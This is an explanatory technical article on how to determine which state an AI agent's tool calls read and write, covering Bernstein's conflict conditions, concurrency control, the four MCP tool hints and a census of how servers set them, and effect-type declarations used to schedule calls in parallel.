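# Finding what state an AI agent's tool calls read and write

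## What a tool call reads and writes, and when two calls conflict

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to decide, at each step of a task, what to do next. The model produces only text. To read a file, run a command or change somebody's calendar, it writes a request with a tool's name and arguments. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A *tool call* is one such request, carried out once. Some tools run on the same machine as the agent, and others belong to outside companies. Many applications reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic released in 2024. It lets an AI application (the client) find out which tools a server offers and call them.

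The server gives the client a tool's name, a prose description and the format of its arguments. The client can use these to make a call, but they are often not enough to tell which state the call depends on and which state it changes. A *resource* is whatever unit of state we choose to track, such as a file, a database row, a calendar event or a mailbox. A call's *read set* R is the set of resources it reads, and its *write set* W is the set of resources it writes. Together they are the call's *footprint*.

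*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents observe and change the state they share only through tool calls. The footprints of an agent's calls therefore cover everything it did to that state and everything it learned from it. Reads need as much care as writes, because a value that a call returns stays in the agent's context, and the model keeps treating it as current after someone else has changed the original.

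### Six calls

Suppose an office assistant makes six calls in one morning. The table uses the notation from *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), in which a resource is written as a type followed by an identifier, with an asterisk as a wildcard.

| | Call | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_file(config.yaml)` | `file:config.yaml` | nothing |
| 2 | `run_shell("make test")` | `file:src/*`, `file:config.yaml` | `file:build/*` |
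| 3 | `find_events(week 10)` | `event:week10/*` | nothing |
| 4 | `create_event(Tuesday of week 10)` | nothing | a new event in `event:week10/*`, `mail:sent` |
| 5 | `send_email(Ana)` | nothing | `mail:sent` |
| 6 | `enrich_contact(Ana)` | unknown | unknown |

The command `make test` compiles a program and runs its tests, following instructions in a file that the project's developers wrote. Creating the event also sends an invitation, which is saved in the sent mailbox. The last tool sends Ana's details to a third-party remote service that looks up more about her, and nobody outside the company that runs the service knows what data it reads or stores.

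The table shows what the first five calls actually do, but someone who saw only the column of calls could not work out the other columns. `config.yaml` does not appear in `make test`, and nothing in the name `create_event` suggests a mailbox. An *opaque call* is one whose footprint cannot be worked out from its name and arguments alone. Lyu and colleagues treat such calls as the normal case for agents.

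### The conflict test

Two calls *conflict* when one of them writes something that the other reads or writes:

W₁ ∩ (R₂ ∪ W₂) ≠ ∅ or W₂ ∩ R₁ ≠ ∅

Two calls that only read never conflict, even when they read the same state. In database theory, there are three kinds of conflict: one call reads what the other wrote, one call overwrites what the other read, or both write to the same state.

The test goes back to Arthur Bernstein, who in 1966 set out three conditions under which two successive parts of a program can run in parallel and still produce the same results. Under the first two, neither part may read a memory location that the other writes. The third allowed both parts to write to the same location, as long as it was overwritten before being read again. Later statements of *Bernstein's conditions* usually simplify the third to a ban on shared writes, which gives the formula above.

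If two calls pass the test, the order in which they run does not matter. Suppose call A ran before call B and the two do not conflict. If B runs first instead, it reads the same values as before, because A wrote nothing that B reads. If B's behaviour depends only on what it reads, it returns the same result and makes the same writes. The same holds for A, because B wrote nothing that A reads. Neither call overwrites the other's writes, so the final state is the same. Two such calls are *independent*. The argument assumes that R and W are complete and that the calls are deterministic. A call that reads the clock or draws a random number may give a different result even when the other call does not affect it.

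*CIS 307*, a set of operating-systems course notes from Temple University, defines R and W for a longer piece of work as the unions of its steps' read sets and write sets. A resource can therefore be in both R and W. For example, `make test` reads build files that it has just written, and a call that appends to a mailbox depends on what the mailbox already held. The table omits such resources from the read column. This doesn't affect the conflict test, because the test already compares everything in W with both of the other call's sets.

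The first five calls form ten pairs, and eight of them pass. `read_file` and `make test` pass because both read `config.yaml` but neither writes it. `find_events` and `create_event` fail because they overlap in week 10 of the calendar, and `create_event` and `send_email` fail because they overlap in the sent mailbox. The five pairs that involve `enrich_contact` remain undecided.

Two calls can fail Bernstein's conditions and still give the same result in either order. For example, if two calls each add one to a counter that starts at 5, they conflict because both read and write the counter, but it ends at 7 whichever runs first. Course notes on parallel programming from the University of Utah describe a family of such computations, called reductions, in which each step combines a new value with a running result. The steps depend on one another, but they are safe to reorder when the combining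 operation is associative. (For an arbitrary order, the operation must also be commutative, as addition is.) Temple University's notes therefore call Bernstein's conditions informative but too demanding.

If each call that increments the counter also returns the new count, swapping two calls changes which caller receives 6 and which receives 7, and an agent may act on that number. Calls that can run in either order also cannot always run at the same time. The Temple notes describe an account holding 1,000 dollars and two deposits, one of 100 and one of 1,000. Each deposit reads the balance, adds to it and stores the sum. If the whole second deposit happens after the first has read the balance but before the first has stored its sum, the account ends at 1,100 dollars, instead of the 2,100 it would hold if the deposits had run one after the other in either order.

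### What footprints are for

The most direct use is running calls in parallel. Kovalenko and Redchych built EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, calendar, mail and tasks, each with a stated footprint. When the model issues several calls in one turn, the executor draws a graph of which calls need another's result and which calls conflict. It then runs the graph level by level, so the turn's duration is the sum of the slowest call times at each level. Their description says that a write must run before a later read or write of an overlapping resource. The full test also orders a read before a later write, as `find_events` followed by `create_event` requires. Under the full test, the six calls form four levels. The first three calls run together, followed by the new event, then the email, and finally `enrich_contact`, which runs alone because nothing rules out a conflict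 with the others. If its provider had shown that it touches only Ana's contact record, it could have run in the first level.

The same problem arises, with higher stakes, when several agents work at once. Lyu and colleagues ran two agents on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of those services, called geo, using whatever version geo was running. A listed the services before B's copy existed and found three to repair. B read geo's version before A repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was left on the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up on the good version. The agents' write sets did not overlap, since A changed existing services and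 B created a new one. The two conflicts arose because each agent's writes changed what the other had already read.

Databases prevent such outcomes with *concurrency control*, which aims at *serializability*, meaning that the result must match what the participants would have produced by running one after another in some order. One classical method locks whatever a participant reads or writes. Another lets everyone proceed and checks at the end whether anything a participant read has since changed. Both methods need the participants' footprints. Lyu and colleagues constructed ten pairs of tasks that would clash. In ten trials of each pair, agents without any coordination reached an acceptable final state 13% of the time. This result shows how harmful clashes can be, but not how common they are in ordinary work.

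A call's read set R and write set W can also help show whether it is safe to retry. This matters when a call times out, because the agent may not know whether it took effect. Lyu and colleagues separate *blind writes*, which set a value regardless of what was there, from *read-modify-writes*, whose effect builds on the earlier state. Overwriting a configuration key is a blind write, and repeating it does no harm. Creating an entry under a number that the server assigns is a read-modify-write, and repeating it makes two entries. If an append counts as a read of the thing appended to, a deterministic call is *idempotent* when R and W don't overlap, because a second run finds the same inputs and leaves the same state as the first. Some calls whose R and W overlap are also idempotent, such as certain updates that merge a change into existing state.

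Even an idempotent call is safe to repeat only if nothing has made a conflicting change since the first attempt. If a call sets a configuration key and another agent then changes it, a retry overwrites the newer value, so the retry needs to be checked for conflicts with whatever ran after the first attempt. Agents do not handle retries reliably on their own. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a study by Jiapeng Li in which frontier agents repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

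We can also use footprints to tell whether two transcripts describe the same behaviour. Suppose one run reads `config.yaml` and then searches the calendar, and another run does these in the opposite order. The calls are independent, so their order doesn't affect what the agent did to the world or could have learned from it. The order of `find_events` and `create_event` does matter, because it shows whether the agent looked at the week before it booked Tuesday.

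Kovalenko and Redchych use this kind of reasoning to clean up recorded traces. Their optimizer drops a read that repeats an earlier one if no write to the same resource came between them, merges single calls into batches, and packs calls into fewer turns. It accepts a rewrite only if replaying the new trace reaches the same final state without new tool errors. Deliberately wasteful plans in their test set averaged 4.52 calls per task, compared with 2.11 for the best plans, and the optimizer brought every wasteful trace down to the best plan's number of calls. Replay works in simulation, but nobody can rerun real emails to check a rewrite, so a rewrite there has to be justified from the stated footprints alone.

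### Before the call and after it

A scheduler needs a call's footprint before the call runs, when it has at most the arguments and sometimes not all of them. In EffectWorld, a call may take an argument from the result of an earlier call in the same turn, and an argument that is still unknown becomes a wildcard. "Move the event that the search finds" then counts as touching `event:*`, which means every event. The footprint also has to include anything the call could read or write in any state it might run in. If a failing test in `make test` would write a crash report next to `config.yaml`, the footprint includes that report even though the tests usually pass.

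Someone judging a finished transcript has more information and less to prove. The transcript contains all the identifiers, and there may also be a log of what each call touched. The argument for swapping two independent calls relied only on what the calls did on one occasion. If the record of that occasion is complete and shows no conflict, each call would have read the same values and done the same thing in the other order. It doesn't matter what `make test` might have written in a different run.

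Completeness is the hard part in both situations, and real footprints are nearly always estimates. An *upper bound* contains everything the call could touch, and perhaps more. A *lower bound* contains only what someone has seen the call touch, and may miss something. For the read set one can write

R⁻ ⊆ R ⊆ R⁺

and likewise for W. Enlarging a set can create an overlap but never remove one. So if the upper bounds of two calls do not conflict, the true footprints do not conflict either, and the calls are independent. If the lower bounds conflict, the conflict is real. Between these outcomes the estimates decide nothing: overlapping upper bounds may owe their overlap to padding, and lower bounds may fail to overlap because the observer missed a read.

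Only an upper bound on what a call reads and writes can establish that it is independent of another call. Ten recorded runs of `make test` that never touch the calendar are good evidence of how the test suite behaved on those ten occasions, but they don't rule out a test that contacts the calendar server on the first of the month. When judging a transcript after the fact, the bound only needs to cover that one run, but it must include everything that run read and wrote.

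In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) also accepts false alarms to avoid missing cases. One failure Khan studies occurs when an agent builds on a value that its author later withdraws. A plain log does not record which operations were withdrawn, so Khan's detector for such logs flags every read of a value that no surviving write in the log produced. It catches all the real cases that leave a surviving reader, but it also flags harmless reads of values that were there from the beginning.

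Loose upper bounds on what a call reads and writes can rule out safe reorderings. The worst-case footprint assumes that a call may read and write everything, so it is always a correct upper bound but never permits any reordering. Broad sets can also cause agents to discard work unnecessarily, even when the sets are accurate. In the cluster experiment, under the method that checks at the end, agent B had started with an audit of all services, so each of A's three repairs counted as a conflict with B's reads. B had to discard about 32 seconds of work, although only one field of its trial copy depended on a value that had changed.

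### Naming the state

All of this assumes that two people listing what a call reads would use the same names and the same level of detail. The level of detail is partly a matter of choice. `config.yaml` can count as a single resource, or each setting in it can count separately. Coarser units produce more conflicts, some of them spurious. If the whole calendar is one resource, creating an event in June conflicts with searching a week in March. Coarser units never hide a real conflict, because two calls that use the same setting also use the file that contains it. Lyu and colleagues arrange resources in a tree, where some nodes are things the system already names, such as files and directories, and others are groupings that agents reason about, such as a cluster. In a tree, the conflict test must check for containment as well as equality, because deleting a directory affects a call that reads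 a file inside it.

The choice of unit also affects whether a write counts as blind. Setting one configuration key is a blind write if the unit is the key, but not if the unit is the file, because the call then reads the file, edits a line and writes everything back.

A search reads the whole range it covers, including the places where it finds nothing, so its read set has to be a pattern such as `event:week10/*` that also matches events nobody has created yet. Suppose `find_events(week 10)` returns two meetings. If the read set held only those two events, a `create_event` call that added a third meeting that week would pass the conflict test because it touches neither, even though it changes what the search returns. Database researchers call an item that turns up in a range after someone has searched it a *phantom*. Agent A's list of services in the cluster experiment failed this way. When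 Lyu and colleagues reran the task with locks, A's lock covered the range it had listed, and B's attempt to create the trial copy conflicted with that lock. Similarly, if a program looks for an optional settings file and finds none, the missing file belongs in R because the program's behaviour depends on its absence.

The list of available tools can also change during a task. Khan describes a "phantom-tool" failure, in which an agent reads the list and chooses a tool, but someone removes that tool during the seconds the agent spends composing the call. A tool list that can change while agents work is therefore one more resource that they read.

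*Aliasing*, where one resource has two names, is the opposite problem to coarse naming and more dangerous. `config.yaml`, its full path from the root of the disk and a link called `settings.yaml` may all lead to the same file. Ana may be identified by name in one tool, by email address in a second and by record number in a third. Comparing these names as strings shows no overlap, so the calls are wrongly treated as independent, and a list that seemed to be an upper bound on what a call touches is not one. The remedy is to translate every name into one canonical identifier before comparing, and to assume an overlap wherever the translation is uncertain. This is mostly routine within a single file system, but two remote services that both store data about Ana may have no common identifier.

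### Writes that no relevant observer sees

Strictly speaking, almost every tool call writes something. Opening a file can update its last-access time. A request to a web service uses up part of a quota and adds a line to the provider's log. Fetching an email may mark it as read. If all of these count as writes, any two requests to the same service conflict because both write to its log, and the conflict test is no longer useful.

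One sensible solution is to decide in advance which observers matter (the agents, the user, the programs that run later) and ignore writes that none of them can see. Bernstein's third condition already contained this idea, since it allowed conflicting writes to a location that nobody would read before it was overwritten. But the list of observers can be wrong. The order of entries in the server log matters if an auditor later uses it to reconstruct events, and the unread flag matters if a later call asks for unread mail. The order of two requests against a quota makes no difference, as with the counter, until only one unit is left and the second request fails.

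Some visible overlaps are harmless. Lyu and colleagues mention an agent that appends a log line to a file another agent has read. The file changes, but nothing the second agent relied on does. A file-level footprint cannot capture that distinction, so they notify the language model of the change and have it judge whether its plan still holds. The model misjudged in five of a hundred trials. That error rate may be acceptable for many tasks, but it was measured on one set of tasks and does not provide the kind of guarantee that disjoint upper bounds do.

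Whether two writes to the sent mailbox conflict depends on who observes them. `create_event` and `send_email` each add one message to it. If a user only cares that both messages went out, their order doesn't matter and the conflict can be ignored. The order may matter to Ana if the email says "as in the invitation I just sent you" and arrives before the invitation. Khan treats emails and payments as effects outside the shared store: they happen when the tool issues them, cancelling the operation afterwards does not undo them, and a runtime may record them as complete in a different order from the one in which they were issued. Kovalenko and Redchych classify sending an email as irreversible because the recipients will have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message.

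## Read-only, destructive, idempotent and open-world hints

When a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server lists its tools, it can attach four true-or-false *hints* to each one. These give the client its earliest evidence about a call's footprint, before anyone makes the call. The protocol's maintainers introduced the hints in the specification revision of 26 March 2025. The table is based on the definitions in the MCP schema.

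| Hint | Meaning if true | Meaning if false | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | The tool may modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates | The tool makes only additive updates | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect on the environment | Repeating a call may have an additional effect | false |
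| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities | The tool works in a closed domain | true |

`destructiveHint` distinguishes updates that delete or overwrite something from additive ones, which only create or append. For `openWorldHint`, the schema gives a web search tool as an example of an open world and a memory tool as an example of a closed one. `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false, because a read-only tool changes nothing, however many times it runs. Servers often send all four values anyway, so the client should ignore `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` when `readOnlyHint` is true.

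Only one value of each hint is a promise about the tool's behavior. For example, a tool with `destructiveHint: true` may destroy something, but it doesn't have to. The default is always the value that isn't a promise. A client that follows the defaults therefore has to assume the worst-case footprint for an unannotated tool, which is that it could change or delete anything, inside or outside the machine, and do so again on every repeated call.

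Under the specification, clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from servers they don't trust. If we assume for now that every hint is accurate, the only question is how much a client can learn from it.

### The newest revision and the open proposals

The newest revision of the specification came out on 28 July 2026, the fifth release according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). None of the changes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) concerns the hints, and the project's Python library still defines the same four with the same defaults. The sample listing on the specification's tools page includes a weather tool with no hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

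The new revision also removes sessions, which does matter for footprints. Earlier revisions let a server tie state to a client's session, so two calls could share state that appeared in neither call's arguments. Now a server that has to remember something between calls issues a handle, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument. Two calls with the same handle very likely share state, and the client can see this. Calls with different handles may still share state, because both handles could lead to the same database.

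The July revision also removes the ability to resume a broken response stream over HTTP. If the stream breaks, the client loses the response and must send the call again as a new request with a new ID, without knowing whether the server already acted on the first one. `idempotentHint` therefore matters more now, because it is the only hint about whether repeating a call to a tool that writes is harmless.

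Anyone who wants new hints has to file a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). A Tool Annotations Interest Group, led by staff of GitHub and OpenAI, reviews these proposals but can only make recommendations. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, lists four drafts under discussion: SEP-1862 on tool resolution, SEP-1913 on trust and sensitivity, SEP-1984 on a comprehensive set of annotations, and SEP-2417 on model preferences for tools. A month earlier, the Model Context Protocol blog had listed proposals for a `trustedHint`, a `secretHint` and an `unsafeOutputHint`, but none of these is on the group's agenda. Model Context Protocol's index, *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, listed 36 accepted and final proposals as of May 2026, none of them for annotations, and the July revision added none.

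The maintainers did settle one earlier idea, a `taskHint`. They gave it a separate field for execution metadata because they decided it was not a hint about behaviour. The July revision dropped that field when long-running tasks moved into an extension.

Of the open drafts, Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* would help most in finding what state a call reads and writes. A tool's hints apply to every call to it. `run_shell` can list a directory or delete it, so its author has to annotate it for the worst command anyone might pass. SEP-1862 would let a client ask the server for metadata about a call with specific arguments before making it. The server could then mark a directory listing as read-only and `make test` as a write.

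SEP-1913 addresses data theft more than conflicts. Its draft adds marks for sensitive, private or malicious data in requests and results, and rules for carrying those marks through a session. The developer kapil8811 submitted a trial library for it in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. The library also lets servers declare where a call's inputs and outputs go. These destinations are the closest of the proposed fields to a footprint of what a call reads and writes.

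### The hints as footprints

`readOnlyHint: true` is the most informative value because it means the write set W is empty. It does not restrict the read set R. `read_file` and `find_events` can both have this value, although one reads a file and the other reads a week of the calendar. Whether a tool counts as read-only also depends on which observers are considered. If "environment" included the provider's request log, hardly any remote tool would be read-only.

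`destructiveHint: false` means that a tool's writes are additive, but it doesn't identify what state they change. `create_event` is additive, yet it changes what `find_events` returns. Sending an email is also additive, even though it can't be undone. An additive call that only creates new items wouldn't affect a read of one existing item, but the client can't determine from the hints whether another call reads only that item.

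`idempotentHint: true` restricts neither set. It doesn't even show that R and W are disjoint, since some calls whose sets overlap are idempotent too.

`openWorldHint: false` does narrow the footprint. If D is the tool's closed domain, then

R ∪ W ⊆ D

But the hint doesn't specify D. Two file tools from different servers can both be closed-world and both edit `config.yaml`. The boundary is also vague. The maintainers note on their blog that "external" might mean outside the company's network or outside the local machine, depending on where the server runs. An operator who knows from the configuration that a memory tool keeps everything in its own folder could use the hint to treat that folder as an upper bound on the tool's footprint. A tool confined to a different folder would then be independent of it. But the operator has to supply the folder names, since the hint only assures them that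 the tool stays inside.

No hint names a resource, and this decides what the conflict test can do with them. Write U for the set of all resources. From the hints alone, the upper bounds are

read-only tool: R⁺ = U, W⁺ = ∅

any other tool: R⁺ = U, W⁺ = U

A closed domain with no name doesn't help here, because it might overlap with anything. If call 1 is not read-only, then W₁⁺ ∩ R₂⁺ = U, which is not empty, so the upper bounds conflict whatever call 2 is. The same holds if call 2 is not read-only, so hints alone can rule out a conflict only when both calls are read-only. If k of n calls are read-only, the hints rule out conflicts in k(k−1)/2 of the n(n−1)/2 pairs. For an agent that makes ten calls, half of them read-only, that is 10 pairs out of 45.

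### Repeating a call and swapping two calls

`idempotentHint` can look like a way around this result, since it marks certain writes as harmless in some sense. But being safe to repeat and being safe to reorder are different properties. A call f is idempotent if, for every state s,

f(f(s)) = f(s)

Two calls f and g commute, as far as the final state goes, if

f(g(s)) = g(f(s))

Idempotence and commutativity do not imply each other. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives increment as an operation that commutes but is not idempotent, and delete as one that is idempotent but does not commute. If a client increments a counter twice from 5, but repeats one of the calls because the reply was lost, the counter ends at 8 instead of 7.

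The `delete-user` tool in the documentation of an MCP toolkit for Nuxt, a web framework, illustrates the opposite case. Its author marks it as destructive and idempotent, because deleting the same user twice has no more effect than deleting the user once. But if another call creates an account under the same identifier, an account remains only if the deletion runs first. Order also matters for overwrites. Setting a configuration key to "on" or to "off" is idempotent, but if both calls run, the final value depends on which runs last.

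Two calls that delete different users do commute, so whether a call commutes depends on the other call as well as on the tool. Trofimov and Novikov call commutativity *relational* for this reason, and add that it often depends on the current state, as with two requests against a quota that is nearly used up. A true-or-false field on a single tool cannot express this. They argue that commutativity must be declared on the resource, where the declaration can cover every pair of operations on it.

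The idempotent hint is of limited help even for retries, because it covers a call's effect on the environment but not its result. A second `delete-user` call may return an error because the user no longer exists, and an agent that retried after a timeout could mistake this for a failed deletion. Many services make retries safe with an *idempotency key*, a label that the client attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the hints cannot supply such a key. A developer whose tool accepts one can document this only in the description of the tool's arguments, where a general-purpose client wouldn't know to look for it.

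### How servers fill in the hints

Trofimov and Novikov also counted what servers declare. They took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026, the day before the new revision, and kept the latest version of each of its 18,688 distinct servers. They excluded 9,454 servers that had no remote address, because querying those would have meant running their code. They asked each of the other 9,234 for its list of tools, without logging in or calling any tool. Of these, 4,318 failed to connect, 74 timed out and four returned an empty list. The remaining 4,838 servers offered 98,291 tools, with a median of 11 per server.

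Of the tools, 74.0% carry at least one hint and 61.7% carry all four. One publisher, pipeworx-io, raises both figures. It runs 1,274 of the responding servers and sets all four fields on every one of its 44,227 tools, which make up 45.0% of the total.

| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
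| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent, open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| Read-only, with a meaningless destructive field | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| Destructive field that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Asserts a destructive operation | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The fourth row of the table is the most common combination of values in the registry, and most instances of it come from one company's template. A client can learn from it only that the tool is read-only, because the destructive and idempotent fields mean nothing for a read-only tool and the open-world value is the default.

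`destructiveHint` is the clearest example of a field that is often set without being informative. Servers set it on 65.8% of tools, but mostly on read-only ones, where it doesn't apply. It applies to 12.9% of tools, and 3.1% are marked as destructive. These two figures are the most robust in the census because they barely change when the largest publisher is excluded. Tools without hints may also delete things, so the share that can do so may be higher than 3.1%.

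The census also gives a rough idea of how often the hints could show that two tools are independent. At least 52.8% of the tools are marked read-only. If a client trusted every hint, it could treat at least 28% of randomly drawn pairs of tools as independent, or at least 7% with the largest publisher excluded. The share in actual use could be much higher, because agents don't choose tools at random and many tasks consist largely of reading. The census doesn't measure that share, because it counts tools rather than calls.

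The census covers only remote servers, so it leaves out the roughly half of the registry's servers that run only as local packages. Tools that read files and run commands on the user's own machine, like those behind calls 1 and 2, typically come from such packages. The census also records what servers declare, not what their tools do. Trofimov and Novikov do not infer intention from the values, since a framework may fill in a field that the tool's author never considered. Some tool authors clearly did consider the values, since 76.7% of servers with several tools and at least one hint use more than one combination. At the median server, though, one combination covers 79.4% of the tools.

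Developers had few examples to copy at first. The protocol's own example server, Everything, had hints on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when maintainers accepted olaservo's *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (2026).

### What clients do with the hints

The maintainers' blog post of March 2026 gives one example of how a client can use each hint. A client can skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool, show a warning before running a destructive one, retry an idempotent call after a failure, and check the output of an open-world tool for untrusted content. The post describes confirmation as the most common use. It also reports that clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults, and that none lets users filter tools by hint or shows the hints in the approval prompt. The closest feature in production is GitHub's read-only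 mode, which about 17% of its users turn on.

*MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, checks the hints when deciding whether a call needs approval. Under the more permissive approval settings, Codex may run a tool marked read-only without asking. For security, it relies on an operating-system sandbox and a separate set of rules instead of the hints. A false hint could therefore cause the user to miss an approval prompt, but it would not by itself lift the sandbox's restrictions.

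Retrying a call because its tool sets `idempotentHint` is riskier than the maintainers' short example suggests. The definition covers only a call repeated with nothing in between, so a careful client would also have to check for conflicting changes since the first attempt, which requires knowing what state the calls read and write.

The maintainers' examples don't include parallel execution, but the hints support a simple rule of running consecutive read-only calls in parallel and every other call alone. This is safe if the hints are accurate, and it would help a coding agent that opens ten files in a row, though writes would still run one at a time.

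The hints' purpose largely explains why they don't identify the state a call touches. The maintainers write that the first three mostly help a client decide whether to ask for confirmation before a call, which depends on the harm that one call could do. A user about to approve a deletion benefits from knowing that the tool deletes things, even if the hint doesn't identify them, because the arguments usually do. But to determine whether two calls are independent, a client has to compare what each one touches.

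### The six calls under the hints

Suppose the office assistant's tools carry the hints below, and the client applies the defaults to every other resource, including those unrelated to a given tool.

| | Call | Hints | Reads at most | Writes at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_file(config.yaml)` | read-only | everything | nothing |
| 2 | `run_shell("make test")` | none | everything | everything |
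| 3 | `find_events(week 10)` | read-only | everything | nothing |
| 4 | `create_event(Tuesday of week 10)` | not read-only, additive | everything | everything, by addition |
| 5 | `send_email(Ana)` | not read-only, additive | everything | everything, by addition |
| 6 | `enrich_contact(Ana)` | claims to be read-only | everything | nothing, if the claim is true |

The true footprints showed that eight of the ten pairs among the first five calls were independent. The hints show this for one pair, `read_file` and `find_events`. If the client accepts the claim about `enrich_contact`, it can also treat that call as independent of both reads, which adds two more pairs.

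None of this shortens the schedule, because `make test` is listed between `read_file` and `find_events` and has no hints. The client must assume that `make test` might overwrite `config.yaml` or change the calendar, so `read_file` has to finish before it starts, and `find_events` has to wait until it is done. The event and email calls then run one at a time. `enrich_contact` still runs last, because the hints don't rule out that the email changes something `enrich_contact` reads. The calls now form six levels instead of the four they formed with the true footprints, and nothing runs in parallel. If the assistant had issued `find_events` directly after `read_file`, the two could have run together, so how much can run in parallel under the hints also depends on the order in which the model lists its calls.

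A client that followed the maintainers' examples would run the two reads without asking, and would also run `enrich_contact` without asking if it trusted the server. `enrich_contact` sends Ana's details to another company. The tool's author could consider it read-only in good faith, because looking someone up doesn't change the assistant's own files or calendar. But if the company keeps the details, the call has written to the company's records, and a later lookup of Ana may return those details.

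## Declared footprints and effect types

MCP's hints cannot show that two writes are independent, because no hint names a resource. A tool's author can provide this information by declaring which resources each call reads and writes. Compiler designers developed a method for this long before AI agents existed, because a compiler can safely reorder two steps of a program only if neither step changes anything the other uses.

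### Effects in a function's type

An ordinary type describes a function's inputs and outputs, and a *type-and-effect system* also records what the function does to stored state. Kovalenko and Redchych trace their tool declarations to a 1988 paper by John Lucassen and David Gifford, in which each expression is labeled with the regions of memory it reads and writes. A compiler can use these labels to tell pure computations from those with effects and decide which ones it may move.

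In this small example, the effect of each function follows the exclamation mark:

```
week_of      : Date → Week      ! {}
count_events : Week → Number    ! {read calendar}
add_event    : Slot → Event     ! {write calendar, write mail}
```

The first function is *pure*, meaning that it computes its result from its arguments alone. Suppose a programmer combines the three:

```
book_if_free(date, slot) =
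    if count_events(week_of(date)) = 0
    then add_event(slot)
```

The compiler works out the effect of the whole from its parts. If e₁ has effect ε₁ and e₂ has effect ε₂, running one after the other has effect ε₁ ∪ ε₂. For a conditional, the compiler takes the union over the condition and every branch, since it can't tell in advance which branch will run. The effect of `book_if_free` is therefore

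{} ∪ {read calendar} ∪ {write calendar, write mail} = {read calendar, write calendar, write mail}

This is an upper bound. In a busy week the function writes nothing, but its type still includes the writes.

The usual notation is Γ ⊢ e : τ | ε, which means that under the assumptions Γ about its variables, the expression e has type τ and effect at most ε. *λ_A* (2026), a formal model of how agents are composed, proposes this form as a future extension. It requires effects to form a *monoid*, meaning that the operation for combining them is associative and combining any effect with "pure" leaves it unchanged. Set union meets both conditions but loses the order in which the effects happen.

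Some functions take other functions as arguments. For example, `map` applies a given function to every item in a list, so its effect depends on which function it receives. An effect system can handle this with a variable:

```
map : (a → b ! ε, List a) → List b ! ε
```

Mapping `week_of` over a list is pure, but mapping `add_event` writes to the calendar and the mailbox. Without the effect variable in its type, `map` would have to declare the worst-case effect. The effects of the shell tool `run_shell` also depend on its argument, but that argument is a plain-text command with no effect type.

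The compiler also checks declarations. If a programmer declares that `book_if_free` only reads the calendar, the compiler rejects the program, because the body calls `add_event`. No comparable check catches a false hint from a server. The compiler's check still depends on a person to state the effects of the most basic operations. These include requests to remote services, because the compiler has no access to the code that answers them.

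### EffectWorld's declarations

Kovalenko and Redchych describe their declarations in EffectWorld, the simulated office, as the same device applied to tools. Each declaration lists a tool's effect, an idempotence flag, and patterns for what the tool reads and writes.

| Effect | What the call does | Examples | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes from its arguments and touches no state | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it if the value is already known |
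| Read | Reads state and changes nothing | Find events, get a contact | Don't repeat it unless a write came in between |
| Write | Makes a change that can be corrected later | Move an event, complete a task | First read the state it changes |
| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches other people or moves money | Delete an event, send an email | Propose it and wait for the user's confirmation |

MCP's `readOnlyHint` doesn't distinguish between the first two rows. Separating them helps the scheduler, because a pure call has an empty footprint and is independent of every other call, whereas a read-only call might read anything. The distinction between the last two rows matters for deciding when to ask the user, but not for the conflict test, since both kinds of call write.

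The footprint patterns refer to the call's arguments. `update_event` reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, and the executor replaces `{event_id}` with the identifier passed in the call. Updates to events 17 and 42 therefore have the footprints `event:17` and `event:42`, which don't overlap.

`find_events` reads `event:*`, a safe but loose bound. An author can avoid false conflicts with other weeks by including the week in the resource's name, as in `event:week10/*`, as long as every tool that touches events uses the same naming scheme.

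### From patterns to a schedule

The executor combines these patterns with a second source of information, which is how results flow from one call to the next. A model in EffectWorld can issue several calls in one turn and refer to the result of an earlier one. Suppose the user has approved moving the budget review and telling Ana about it, and the model issues:

```
1  find_events("budget review")
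2  get_contact("Ana")
3  update_event($1.events[0].id, new time)
4  send_email($2.email, text)
```

Here `$1.events[0].id` stands for the identifier of the first event that call 1 finds. The executor then proceeds as follows:

1. It draws an arrow from each call to any call that uses its result. This gives 1 → 3 and 2 → 4.
2. It fills in the footprint patterns. The event's identifier is still unknown, so call 3 reads and writes `event:*`.
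3. It compares the footprints of each pair and draws an arrow from the earlier call to the later one if they conflict. Calls 1 and 3 conflict under the full test, but the graph already contains that arrow. Call 4 writes to the mailbox, which no other call touches.
4. It puts every call with no incoming arrows in the first level, every call that depends only on the first level in the second, and so on. Calls 1 and 2 run together, followed by calls 3 and 4.
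5. After each level, it substitutes the results into the calls that were waiting for them. At the end, it returns one result per call to the model.

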